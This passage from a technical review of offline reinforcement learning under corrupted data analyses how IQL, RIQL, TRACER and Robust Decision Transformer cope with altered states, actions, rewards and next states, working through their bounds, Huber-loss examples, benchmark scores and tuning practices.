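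The reward attacks are also milder than they look. They corrupt a random 30% of records, so a network that averages over similar records learns an expected reward of 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r under the sign flip. Scaling every reward by the same factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. IQL accordingly averages 57.8 under the adversarial reward attack, almost the same as under the random one.

Doubling the scale of the adversarial attack replaces r with −2r and lowers the expected reward to 0.1r. IQL's score then falls from 73.5 to 22.9 on Walker2d and from 57.3 to 24.7 on Hopper, not far above the imitation scores of 16.0 and 19.5. Smaller rewards lead to smaller advantages, which make IQL's weights nearly equal, so it behaves almost like plain imitation.

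Altered next states are IQL's main weakness. Under the random attack it scores 1.3 on Hopper, where imitation scores 19.5, and under the adversarial attack it scores 1.3 on Hopper and −0.1 on Walker2d. This is probably because IQL avoids unseen actions but not unseen states. The target r + γV(s′) uses V at the altered next state, which may be a combination of joint angles and speeds that V was not trained on. The resulting error spreads to Q and then to V at earlier states. Yang and colleagues trace the failure to extreme values among these targets, and their variant of IQL uses a different loss to handle them.

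The failure also depends on the dataset. On medium-expert data, IQL scores 69.7 on Hopper under the same random attack. Its average over all random attacks there is 81.5, compared with 69.3 for imitation. In four maze tasks where a random 20% of records are corrupted and reward comes only at the goal, IQL averages 19.4 and imitation averages 0.

### Is supervised policy learning the reason?

Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness to its policy step, which is a form of supervised learning. To test this, they corrupted all four elements of the Walker2d and Hopper data, each in 10% of the records, and compared IQL with three variants:

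- IQL with τ = 0.5, so that V is a plain mean.
- IQL without V, which evaluates the policy's own action at the next state but keeps weighted imitation.
- IQL with its usual Q and V, but with a policy that simply maximizes Q.

Full IQL did better than all three. The variant that maximizes Q scored close to zero, below plain imitation. Yang and colleagues conclude that expectile regression helps but that supervised policy learning matters most.

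The experiment only partly supports this explanation. A policy that maximizes Q can choose actions that don't appear in the data, a problem IQL was meant to solve on clean data. Without a clean-data run of the same variant, its near-zero score could reflect this ordinary failure instead of corruption. SQL also trains its policy by weighted imitation, yet it averages 3.3 under random state corruption, compared with 33.5 for IQL. Supervised policy learning is therefore clearly not sufficient for robustness, though it may be necessary.

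### A bound on the damage

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation, Theorem 3 of their paper. It starts from the policy that IQL's third loss tries to imitate. Let V* be the optimal value function, 𝒯 the clean Bellman operator and 𝒯̃ the corrupted one. With clean and corrupted data, the imitated policies are

$$\pi_E(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta[\mathcal TV^*-V^*](s,a)},\qquad \tilde\pi_E(a\mid s)\propto\pi_D(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta[\tilde{\mathcal T}V^*-V^*](s,a)},$$

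where π_μ is the policy that collected the clean data and π_D gives the share of each action in the corrupted log. The networks learn approximations π_IQL and π̃_IQL of these policies.

The coverage assumption has two parts. In the clean environment, π_E visits no state-action pair more than M times as often as the clean data do, and π̃_E visits none more than M times as often as the corrupted log does. For β = 1 the theorem then states

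$$V^{\pi_{IQL}}-V^{\tilde\pi_{IQL}}\le\frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\big)+\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are the average Kullback–Leibler divergences between the imitated policies and what the networks learn, on clean and corrupted data. The proof has five steps:

1. Split the difference in return into three gaps: from π_IQL to π_E, from π_E to π̃_E, and from π̃_E to π̃_IQL. The outer two are imitation errors and the middle one is the corruption error.
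2. Bound each gap by R_max/(1−γ)² times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities. This follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard formula for the gap between two policies' returns.
3. Use Pinsker's inequality, which bounds that distance by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Replace the average over states that the policy visits with an average over the data, at the cost of a factor M.
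5. For the corruption error, bound the ratio π̃_E/π_E at record i by (ζ′_i)² exp(2βζ_i). One factor ζ′_i exp(βζ_i) comes from the action itself and another from the sum that normalizes the probabilities. The logarithms of these ratios add up to a total of order ζ.

The corruption part of the proof applies step 4 to individual actions, where the logarithm can be negative and the inequality can fail. Applying the step to the whole divergence at each state, which is never negative, fixes the proof without changing the result.

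The square root comes from step 3 and is avoidable. If no action's probability changes by more than a factor e^η at some state, the distance between the two policies there is at most e^η − 1. It also never exceeds 2, so it is at most 2η. Averaging this over the log gives

$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\tilde\pi_E}\le\frac{4MR_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\zeta}{N}.$$

This is smaller than the published corruption term whenever Mζ/N is below 1/4. Above 1/4, the published term exceeds R_max/(1−γ)², which for γ = 0.99 is fifty times the largest possible difference in return. At γ = 0.99, the corruption error is therefore linear in ζ/N wherever the theorem is informative, like the corruption term of Ye and colleagues.

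### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the true V* is known, so corruption can change only the final weighting of the recorded actions, and errors cannot build up through repeated updates of Q and V. On Hopper with false next states, IQL fails during value learning, so the theorem does not explain its worst result. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that, with unlimited data and τ going to 1, IQL recovers the best value among recorded actions, and that a Huber loss preserves this under heavy-tailed noise with mean zero. But the experiments use τ = 0.7, and an adversary who picks the lowest-value next states does not produce noise with mean zero.

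The bound also compares the learned policy with clean IQL, not with the optimal policy. In the workshop, the policy that IQL imitates on clean data with β = 1 earns 0.72, compared with 0.71 for plain imitation, 0.76 for always running the machine and 0.80 for the best policy. In step 5, β multiplies ζ_i, so lowering β tightens the bound. At β = 0, false rewards and next states drop out of the bound because the policy no longer uses them. Plain imitation therefore counts as perfectly robust to such errors, however little it earns.

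The imitation errors are also a problem for the tested version of IQL, whose policy always outputs one action in a given state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures these errors and is infinite if the learned policy gives probability zero to actions that the imitated policy takes. A one-action policy does this unless the imitated policy always outputs the same action. The theorem thus applies to the version with a normal distribution, which generally scored lower.

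The coverage condition on the corrupted log can fail even when ζ is moderate. Suppose someone relabels the state as "good" in all 370 workshop records of a worn machine. The shares of running and servicing recorded for a good machine hardly change, so the policy learned from this log still runs the machine and wears it out. But the log no longer contains the worn state, so M is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

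Even with good coverage, the corruption term vanishes only if ζ grows more slowly than N. Yang and colleagues call this assumption mild, but it fails in their benchmark, where they alter 30% of every log, whatever its length.

### How it relates to the earlier bounds

In a remark after the proof, Yang and colleagues compare the theorem with the results of Zhang and colleagues. They use the conversion ζ ≤ εN, which holds only for rescaled values and unaltered states and actions, to get a corruption term of order √ε. They say this matches the earlier rate, which is true for partial coverage but not for uniform coverage, where the earlier rate is linear in ε.

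Yang and colleagues add that their result allows every record to be corrupted, which is correct if the alterations are small enough to keep ζ low. They also point out that IQL needs no robust regression oracle and outperforms "LSVI-type algorithms", by which they mean EDAC and MSG. Neither uses robust regression or a bonus that accounts for ε, so the experiments do not test R-LSVI.

The two theorems also bound different quantities. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss against any covered policy, but their guarantee requires knowing ε when coverage is poor. IQL doesn't use ε, and their two-armed bandit illustrates the loss that can result. Its log has 100 rewards of 1 for arm 1 and 900 rewards averaging 0.5 for arm 2. With β = 1, IQL picks arm 1 about 15% of the time. If the rewards for arm 1 are false and its true reward is zero, IQL loses 0.08 against the best arm. If they are genuine, it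 loses 0.42. The IQL theorem bounds only the difference between IQL trained on the corrupted log and IQL trained on the true one, which is 0.05 when the rewards are false and zero when they are genuine.

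## Robust implicit Q-learning: the Huber loss and quantile estimators

Yang and colleagues developed Robust IQL (RIQL) to fix IQL's failure when next states are altered. RIQL normalizes the states, trains Q with a Huber loss instead of a squared error, and uses a quantile of several Q-estimates instead of the lower of two.

### Targets with long tails

IQL fits Q(s, a) to the target r + γV(s′), and an altered next state can make this target extreme. Yang and colleagues collected 2,048 targets after 3 million updates of IQL. Altered rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets, but altered next states gave it long tails. In the published version, the plot of the Hopper targets has an axis from −1,000 to 1,000 around the mean. For comparison, a Hopper that earns 3 per step, or 3,000 over 1,000 steps, has a discounted return of at most 300 with γ = 0.99.

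They measure the tails by the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of their average second power:

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^4}{\big(\frac1N\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^2\big)^2}.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Altered next states raise the kurtosis on both Hopper and Walker2d, to about 6 at most, and IQL generally gets lower returns where the kurtosis is higher. The formula in the paper puts the outer square inside the sum, which makes it equal the number of samples, 2,048, whatever the data, so the plotted values must come from the standard formula.

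Kurtosis is only a rough measure of the damage from corruption. The 2,048 targets belong to different states, so their spread partly reflects real differences in value between those states. Kurtosis is also sensitive to rare extremes but not to bias. If 30% of otherwise equal targets all drop by the same amount, the mean falls by 30% of that amount, but the kurtosis is 1.8, below that of a normal distribution. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL Under Diverse Data Corruption* later found heavy tails in the learned policy as well, in a setting where training continues online.

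### One false target, two losses

The Huber loss of an error u is quadratic up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it:

$$l^\delta(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u^2}{2\delta}&\text{if }|u|\le\delta,\\[4pt]|u|-\dfrac{\delta}{2}&\text{if }|u|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

The textbook version is δ times as large, which doesn't change where the minimum lies.

Suppose five records show the same action in the same state. Four have the targets 9, 10, 10 and 11. The fifth has a target of −60 because someone altered its next state. The least-squares estimate is the mean, −4, and the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 9.67. The table gives the loss of each record at both estimates.

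| Target | Squared error at −4 | Squared error at 9.67 | Huber loss at −4 | Huber loss at 9.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 169 | 0.44 | 12.5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 196 | 0.11 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 196 | 0.11 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 225 | 1.78 | 14.5 | 0.83 |
| −60 | 3,136 | 4,853 | 55.5 | 69.2 |
| Total | 3,922 | 4,856 | 109.5 | 70.3 |

Under the squared error, a record's pull is proportional to its distance from the estimate, so minimizing the error moves the estimate away from the four good records and toward the bad one. Under the Huber loss, no record's pull exceeds 1. If the false target were −6,000, the mean would fall to −1,192, but the Huber estimate would stay at 9.67.

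A smaller δ brings the estimate closer to the median. In this example, the estimate is 9.95 for δ = 0.1 and 9.25 for δ = 3. It equals the mean once δ reaches 56, the distance from the mean to the false target.

The drawback of this protection is that the loss treats a rare real event the same as a corrupted one. If an action leads to a target of 10 in 95% of cases and to a real accident worth −60 in the rest, its true average is 6.5, but the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 9.95. The learner therefore overrates a dangerous action by almost 3.5. The simulated robots in the benchmark move deterministically, so the scores below don't reflect this drawback.

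### Why the lower of two estimates keeps falling

IQL's code uses clipped double Q-learning, which does not appear in its three losses. It trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates to train V and to weight the recorded actions. Yang and colleagues argue that this penalizes corrupted records, since the networks disagree more about them. When they removed the second network, IQL did clearly worse on Hopper and Walker2d under most attacks, but better when next states were altered.

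A simple model explains the exception. Suppose the two networks' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The lower estimate is then 0.56σ below the truth on average. V learns this error, the next target includes it multiplied by γ = 0.99, and the following update adds another 0.56σ. The total error levels off at about 56σ.

The values stop falling only if σ, the disagreement between the networks, is constant. With altered next states, the targets contain extreme values of V, and σ can grow with the size of those values. If σ is a fraction c of the current value's size, each round multiplies a large negative value by 0.99 × (1 + 0.56c). This factor exceeds 1 when c is above 0.018, so the values fall without limit once the networks disagree by about 2% of the values' size. IQL's expectile raises the values, but only to the extent that the recorded actions differ in value.

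Yang and colleagues plot IQL's average Q-value on Hopper with altered next states, and it falls thousands below zero on an axis that extends to −4,000. For a Q-value of −4,000 to be correct, the robot would have to lose 40 units of reward at every step forever.

### A quantile in place of the minimum

RIQL trains K networks and sorts their estimates for a given state and action. It then takes the α-quantile Q_α, which is at position α(K − 1) + 1 in the sorted list, and interpolates if that position is not a whole number.

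Take five networks with the estimates 82, 90, 95, 97 and 106. For α = 0.1 the position is 1.4, so the quantile lies 40% of the way from 82 to 90, at 85.2. For α = 0.25 the position is 2 and the quantile is 90, and α = 0.5 gives the median, 95. With K = 2 the formula becomes

$$Q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\min(Q_1,Q_2)+\alpha\max(Q_1,Q_2),$$

and α = 0 gives back IQL's minimum.

Yang and colleagues use an approximation for normal samples to show that the quantile equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The table lists this multiple, calculated from the exact expected values of sorted normal samples.

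| Number of networks | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

The quantile can give a larger penalty than the minimum it replaces. Five networks with α = 0.1 give a penalty of 0.90σ, while IQL's minimum over two networks gives 0.56σ. RIQL used this five-network setting on Halfcheetah with adversarial next states and still scored 35.8 against IQL's 26.7, so much of the protection against collapsing values must come from the Huber loss. On Hopper with altered next states, RIQL used the median, which adds no penalty.

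The penalty lowers the values from which V learns and reduces the weight of uncertain records when the policy imitates the log. These weights depend exponentially on the advantage, with β = 3, so if the penalty on a record rises by 1 while V at that state stays the same, the record's weight falls by a factor of about 20. Yang and colleagues measured larger penalties on altered records than on clean ones. Other ensemble methods use the same kind of uncertainty mainly to discourage actions that are missing from the log, whereas RIQL applies it only to recorded actions.

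### Normalization and the training loop

One change, putting all coordinates of the state on the same scale, needs no new loss. Yang and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate over all 2N states and next states, because a state and the next state in the same record can be corrupted independently. They then replace s by (s − μ)/σ. Earlier researchers had found that this makes little difference on clean data. With corrupted data, it helped IQL in most of the settings tested, probably because coordinates with large values no longer dominate the network's input.

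The mean and standard deviation are themselves sensitive to outliers. The benchmark's noise barely affects them because it adds at most one standard deviation to 30% of the states, which raises the estimated standard deviation by about 2.5%. But if a coordinate has standard deviation 1, a single forged reading of a million in a log of 400,000 records would raise the estimate to about 1,100. Normalization would then shrink all genuine values of that coordinate to almost the same number. Using the median and interquartile range instead would avoid this.

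The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Normalize all states and next states.
2. Initialize a policy, a value network V and K Q-networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.
3. Draw 256 records at random from the log.
4. Update V with IQL's expectile loss, τ = 0.7, using Q_α(s, a) as the value to approach.
5. Update each Q-network separately with the Huber loss of r + γV(s′) − Q_i(s, a).
6. Update the policy to imitate the recorded actions with weight exp(3(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))). For a policy that outputs a single action, this means minimizing the weighted squared distance to the recorded action.
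7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 three million times.

All K networks learn from the same target, so they can all give the same wrong value, as other ensembles can. Training takes 9.2 seconds per 1,000 updates on Hopper, compared with 8.7 for IQL and 14.1 for EDAC.

### Testing Lemma 5

Yang and colleagues justify the Huber loss with a theorem, their Lemma 5. It assumes that, for a fixed V, each target equals the true Bellman value plus noise:

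$$r+\gamma V(s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde s\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(\tilde s)]+\epsilon,\qquad \mathbb E[\epsilon\mid s,a]=0,\qquad \mathbb E|\epsilon|^{1+\nu}<\infty.$$

The paper conditions the mean on s′ as well, which can't be right, because the next state fixes V(s′) and would leave almost nothing random. Under the corrected assumption, Huber regression with a suitable δ gives an estimate Q̂ with

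$$\sup_{s,a}\big|\hat Q(s,a)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\big|\;\lesssim\;N^{-\min\{\nu/(1+\nu),\,1/2\}}.$$

With a million records, the rate is 0.001 for noise with finite variance (ν = 1) and 0.01 for ν = 0.5, where the variance can be infinite. The proof gives every state-action pair its own coordinate and applies a theorem from *Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017).

That theorem requires the threshold to grow with the sample size n. Sun and colleagues show that with a fixed threshold, Huber regression stays biased when the noise is asymmetric, as in the example of the rare accident. For noise with finite variance, they recommend a threshold of about the standard deviation of the responses times √(n/log n). RIQL instead keeps its threshold δ fixed, at 3 or less.

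The difference matters as soon as the false targets are biased. Suppose 10,000 records show one state-action pair whose true target is 10, and an adversary alters the next state in 30% of them so that the target becomes −60. The mean is then −11 and the standard deviation 32. The recommended threshold, which satisfies the theorem, is about 1,060. This is larger than any error in the data, so the Huber loss stays quadratic for every record and the estimate is −11, the same as for least squares. Setting δ = 1 limits the effect of the corruption and gives an estimate of 9.57, but the theorem does not cover that threshold.

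Lemma 5 fails here because it takes the mean of the recorded targets as the quantity to recover, and the adversary has moved that mean. Sun and colleagues state that their robustness concerns heavy tails and differs from robustness in Huber's contamination model. The lower bound by Zhang and colleagues also shows that the lemma can't hold here, since the lemma's error bound vanishes as the log grows, which no method can achieve when an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the log.

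Random noise on the next state also violates the assumption. An upright robot has a high value, and tilting it in either direction lowers the value, so noise that averages to zero in the joint angles doesn't average to zero in V.

With a fixed small δ, the error is bounded but permanent, like the shift of a median. If the genuine targets are normally distributed and 30% of the records are far too low, that shift is 0.57 standard deviations, which is far better than the −11 of least squares. This bound also explains RIQL's gains better than Lemma 5 does, but it holds only if most records for the pair or its close neighbours are genuine.

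Even for pure heavy tails, the lemma depends on an unstated condition. The theorem behind it requires every pair to appear in the log and multiplies the error by 1/ξ, where ξ is the share of the rarest pair. For the workshop, with 1,000 records and a noise level of 0.2, the full bound is about 5.7 with 94% confidence, although no average profit exceeds 0.5. In a robot's continuous state space, hardly any pair occurs twice. In the benchmark, moreover, the altered next states lie within a bounded range around real ones, where a network's output is also bounded. All moments of the noise, including the variance, are therefore finite, and least squares would reach the same rate in N.

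### Correct targets in the wrong place

The Huber loss limits the influence of a wrong target, but not of a wrong input. In the earlier regression example with eight records and a true slope of 2, least squares gives a slope of 0.11, and the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 does even worse, giving 0.02. The loss caps the error of record 8, whose input is false, but the record's influence on the slope is the capped error times x, and its x is ten times larger than any other record's.

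Sun and colleagues make the same point about their own estimator and add a step that cuts off extreme inputs. In a simulation by Pensia and colleagues, removing 30 of 200 points based on their inputs clearly improved both Huber regression and least trimmed squares. RIQL has no such step. Its normalization rescales all states and removes none.

A filter of that kind would detect little of the corruption in the benchmark anyway. The attacks shift each coordinate by at most one standard deviation, so an altered state seldom looks extreme. It harms the learner because the record's reward and next state, though genuine, belong to another state, and all three kinds of network learn from this mismatch. The policy, for example, learns to take an action in a position where the robot never took it. An altered next state affects V and the policy only through the Q-networks.

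In a Walker2d test with 0 to 50% of the records altered, RIQL performed worst when the states were altered. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the additional shift between the states in the log and those the robot meets at test time.

### Scores

The table shows normalized scores averaged over the three robots, under the protocol described for IQL.

| Altered entry | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
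|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

RIQL loses 17% of its clean score under random attacks and 22% under adversarial ones, about half as much as IQL. Altered next states account for 59% of RIQL's total gain over IQL under random attacks and 48% under adversarial ones. When next states are altered on Hopper, IQL scores 1.3 under either attack, while RIQL scores 51.5 under the random attack and 65.7 under the adversarial one. On Walker2d, the adversarial attack leaves IQL with −0.1 and RIQL with 60.6. RIQL's two adversarial scores each have a standard deviation of 21 across seeds.

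Other methods beat RIQL in several settings. Plain imitation beats it on Halfcheetah with random state noise, 33.4 to 27.3, and CQL beats it on Hopper with adversarial states, 78.0 to 50.8. Ensemble methods handle altered actions better in some cases. EDAC beats RIQL on Hopper under random noise, 100.8 to 90.6, and MSG beats it on Halfcheetah, 52.0 to 42.9. Decision Transformer beats RIQL on all three robots under random state noise, with the largest margin on Walker2d, 54.5 to 28.4. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* reports that methods like RIQL, which learn from their own value estimates, still fall short when the corrupted dataset is small.

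Yang and colleagues repeated the Walker2d and Hopper tests with alterations twice as large. RIQL averaged 71.6 under random attacks and 46.6 under adversarial ones, compared with 46.6 and 20.8 for IQL. On Walker2d with random state noise, however, RIQL's score rose from 28.4 to 50.3 when the noise doubled. More noise should not help, so a gap of 20 points in a single test may reflect which records were altered or the settings chosen for that run.

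RIQL averages 95.3 on medium-expert data, compared with 81.5 for IQL, and 34.5 on the four maze tasks, compared with 19.4. The largest gain on the maze tasks, from 12.4 to 61.0, comes with altered rewards in one of the medium mazes. On the three robots, UWMSG, the uncertainty-weighted method of Ye and colleagues, averages 34.0 under random attacks and 20.0 under adversarial ones. This is better than plain MSG but far below RIQL.

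### Which change does the work

To measure the effect of each of the three changes, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested on corrupted Walker2d and Hopper data. They had altered each of the four entries in its own random 20% of the records, so about 59% of the records contained at least one false entry. Each removal lowered the average return, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

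Normalization helped against each of the four types of attack. The Huber loss helped more against altered rewards and next states, which corrupt the target, than against altered states and actions, which corrupt the input. Regression theory predicts this pattern.

The quantile showed the opposite pattern, helping more when states and actions were altered. This is surprising, because the failure that motivated it occurs when next states are altered. In this test, the version without the quantile used the minimum of two networks but kept the Huber loss. Probably the Huber loss had already removed most of the extreme values that make the minimum unstable, and the quantile mainly added a stronger penalty on doubtful records.

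### How the settings were chosen

RIQL adds three hyperparameters to IQL's. Yang and colleagues searched K in {3, 5}, α in {0.1, 0.25, 0.5} and δ in {0.1, 0.5, 1, 3}, and chose among the 24 combinations separately for each robot and attack. They kept IQL's own hyperparameters fixed. The twelve cases with random corruption use nine different combinations, and the twelve with adversarial corruption use six. For adversarial rewards, δ is 3 on Walker2d and 0.1 on Hopper. They also tuned by task and attack in the mazes, where one δ, 0.05, lies outside the stated grid.

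They describe only one evaluation, which runs the trained policy for ten episodes in the clean simulator and averages over four seeds. They give no rule for choosing settings from the corrupted log alone, so they presumably chose them using the same clean returns they report as scores.

Chance alone cannot explain RIQL's lead over IQL, which is 16 points under random attacks and 23 under adversarial ones. The best of 24 equally good settings would score about 1.95 standard errors too high on average. The standard deviation across seeds is typically 4 points under random attacks and 7 under adversarial ones, so picking the best setting would inflate the score by roughly 4 and 7 points, respectively.

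The larger concern, as with UWMSG, is tuning with information that a user would not have. If the best settings really differ by attack, the scores benefit from knowing which entry is false and from testing policies in a clean environment. The mixed attack is closer to a real user's situation, and there K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 did best or nearly best. Yang and colleagues recommend a somewhat larger α, such as 0.25, when only next states are false. They also found that RIQL needs less tuning with a normal distribution over actions than with a single action, though the single-action version can score higher on average when more of the log is corrupted.

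In the RIQL paper, the Huber loss is described as approaching the squared error as δ goes to 0 and the absolute error as δ grows, but the paper's formula gives the reverse. In the experiment, δ = 0.1 gave results closest to IQL, and δ = 3 did slightly worse than δ = 1. If the code follows the formula, δ = 0.1 gave the most outlier-resistant of the four losses but the least improvement over IQL, perhaps because a nearly absolute loss converges slowly. If the code uses δ the other way round, the published values don't mean what the formula implies. Anyone who reimplements RIQL should check how the code uses δ before copying the published values.

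## Deep methods proposed since 2024

RIQL is weakest when states are corrupted or when several entries of a record are corrupted at once. Later methods change how each record is weighted, the type of model trained, the dataset, the optimizer or the form of the policy. Most of the papers use RIQL as the baseline, but their experiments differ in the amount of data, the attacks and the tuning.

### TRACER: a distribution of returns instead of one value

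*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* introduces TRACER, which keeps RIQL's ensemble, Huber loss and imitation-based policy step. But its five networks use 32 sampled quantiles to estimate a distribution of returns for each record, instead of a single value.

TRACER adds three small networks that each reconstruct one entry of a record (the state, action or reward) from the return distribution and the other entries. The return networks must give similar distributions when a reconstructed entry replaces the recorded one. This should reduce the influence of entries that do not fit the rest of their record.

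TRACER also weights each record by 1/exp(𝓗), where 𝓗 is the entropy of the record's return distribution, a measure of spread. For a uniform distribution, exp(𝓗) equals the width of the interval, so doubling the width halves the weight. As the equations are written, this weight applies only to the losses for the reconstructed entries. The main loss, which fits returns to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, gives every record full weight, and only the Huber loss limits the effect of a corrupted next state.

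Entropy also rises when outcomes are random. In the workshop, running a good machine on day 1 gives a total of 1.0 or 0.7, while servicing it always gives 0.6, so an uncorrupted record of running gets less weight. Twenty forged records that agree produce a narrow distribution and keep their weight.

One experiment tested whether entropy identifies corruption by drawing batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records. The share of batches in which the corrupted half had the higher average entropy rose during training, with fluctuations. But averaging over 32 records can make a weak signal look strong. If the two groups' entropies were normally distributed with means a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the corrupted half would have the higher average in 84% of batches, while a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 57% of the time.

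TRACER's main tests follow RIQL's protocol, including its four seeds and full datasets. With one kind of entry corrupted per run, TRACER averages 61.1 under random attacks and 58.1 under adversarial ones, compared with RIQL's published scores of 60.0 and 56.2. Both leads are about as large as their standard errors. The TRACER paper reports 18 wins in 24 settings, but two of these are ties.

TRACER's lead is clearer when all four entries are altered, each in its own random 30% of the records, so 76% of records have at least one altered entry. TRACER averages 28.5 under random attacks and 20.6 under adversarial ones, compared with 23.3 and 17.3 for RIQL. On medium-expert data with the same random attacks, it scores 55.5 on Hopper and 47.0 on Walker2d, where RIQL scores 3.9 and 23.6. In two maze tasks, TRACER scores about 7 and RIQL 0.

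On Hopper, raising the corruption rate for each entry from 10% to 50% lowers TRACER's score from 79.6 to 19.7, and more than half of that drop comes between 20% and 30%. RIQL's score rises from 43.9 to 55.9 when the corruption rate goes from 10% to 20%, which shows how noisy results from four seeds are.

According to the paper, TRACER reuses RIQL's hyperparameters for the single-entry tests, but the listed values differ. The Huber threshold for adversarial rewards on Walker2d is 0.1 instead of 3, and the twelve random cases use three combinations of settings, whereas RIQL used nine. Tuning per attack is therefore unlikely to explain TRACER's small lead. For Hopper with all four entries attacked, the threshold is 0.001, far below RIQL's grid, so TRACER was tuned for that test.

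In a separate two-seed test on Hopper, a threshold of 0.01 gave 82.2 under adversarial rewards and a threshold of 1 gave 51.3. In RIQL's ablation, 1 did better than 0.1, so the best threshold is uncertain. Training takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 updates, about twice as long as RIQL.

### The guarantee behind TRACER

TRACER comes with a theorem that bounds the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the return distributions of the policies learned from corrupted and clean data. This distance is the average amount by which one would have to move returns to turn one distribution into the other:

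$$W_1\le\frac{2M\,r_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{1-e^{-M\zeta/N}}+\sqrt{1-e^{-e_1}}+\sqrt{1-e^{-e_2}}\Big).$$

Here r_max is the largest expected reward, and ζ, M, e₁ and e₂ are the cumulative corruption, the coverage constant and the two imitation errors from the IQL theorem. The proof closely follows that theorem's proof but replaces Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which keeps each square root below 1.

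The coverage assumption is stronger than before. It also requires that the policies IQL would imitate on clean and on corrupted data visit each state with frequencies that differ by at most a factor of M. Corruption that leads the robot to different states can break this condition.

The proof also starts from the true optimal values, so it does not involve the return networks, the reconstructions or the entropy weights, and the same argument would cover plain IQL. For γ = 0.99 and the smallest possible M, which is 1, the corruption term is informative only when ζ/N is below 0.000025. In a log of 400,000 records, ζ must therefore be below 10, but one altered next state can add up to 200 to it.

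### Learning actions from sequences

TRACER still learns values by bootstrapping, so each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* avoids this by building on Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the last 20 steps of an episode. Each step includes the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that point to the end of the episode. At test time the user enters a high return-to-go, and the model produces actions that came before high returns in the log.

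A false state is then one input among many, and its error cannot spread through value updates. False rewards still do harm because each one changes the return-to-go of all earlier steps. A Hopper episode in the full log lasts about 200 steps. If 30% of its rewards are replaced with random numbers between −30 and 30, the return shifts by about 130 in either direction. For comparison, a robot earning 3 per step collects 600 over the episode.

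The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three changes. It randomly drops 10% or 20% of the features that represent each input, so that the model relies less on any single one. It also predicts rewards as well as actions and gives each prediction the weight

$$w=e^{-\beta\delta^2},$$

where δ is the current prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 leaves the weight at 0.99 and an error of 2 lowers it to 0.02. The third change, a correction of the log itself, is closer to the data-recovery methods below.

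The weights rely on false actions being harder to predict than genuine ones, but rare good actions are hard to predict too. If running a worn machine is coded as 0 and servicing it as 1, a model that has learned only the average action in the workshop log predicts 0.05, so a genuine service has an error of 0.95. With β = 1 its weight is 0.41. With β = 30, the value used for RDT on the Kitchen tasks, it is almost zero. The return-to-go can prevent this only if it helps the model identify which records contain a service.

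### A tenth of the data

RDT's main tests use small datasets. They keep 10% of the trajectories for the three walking robots, which leaves 20 for Halfcheetah, and 1% for Adroit, a simulated hand. The dataset for Kitchen, a simulated arm, is already small and is used in full. The attacks corrupt states, actions or rewards in 30% of the steps, either randomly or adversarially, but do not attack next states separately. Each result is averaged over four seeds.

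Across 27 settings with random corruption, RDT averages 57.8, compared with 45.1 for Decision Transformer, 31.1 for plain imitation and 29.3 for RIQL. Under adversarial corruption, RDT averages 54.3 and RIQL 30.1. The Adroit logs come from an expert, which favors methods that copy actions. On the walking robots alone, RIQL beats imitation under random corruption, 13.7 to 9.1, but RDT scores 28.0, about twice as high as RIQL.

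The size of the log probably explains much of the reversal. In the full-log tests by Yang and colleagues, RIQL scored well above plain Decision Transformer under random attacks. Averaged over only the attacks on states, actions and rewards, RIQL scores 60.9 with the full log and 13.7 with a tenth of it. These figures are only roughly comparable because the attack on states differs, but RIQL evidently needs a lot of data to learn its values.

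Giving RIQL's policy the same transformer as RDT improved its results substantially, mostly on Adroit, but RIQL still performed worse than RDT overall. In an ablation on three datasets, the error-based weights contributed most to RDT's gain, especially under reward attacks.

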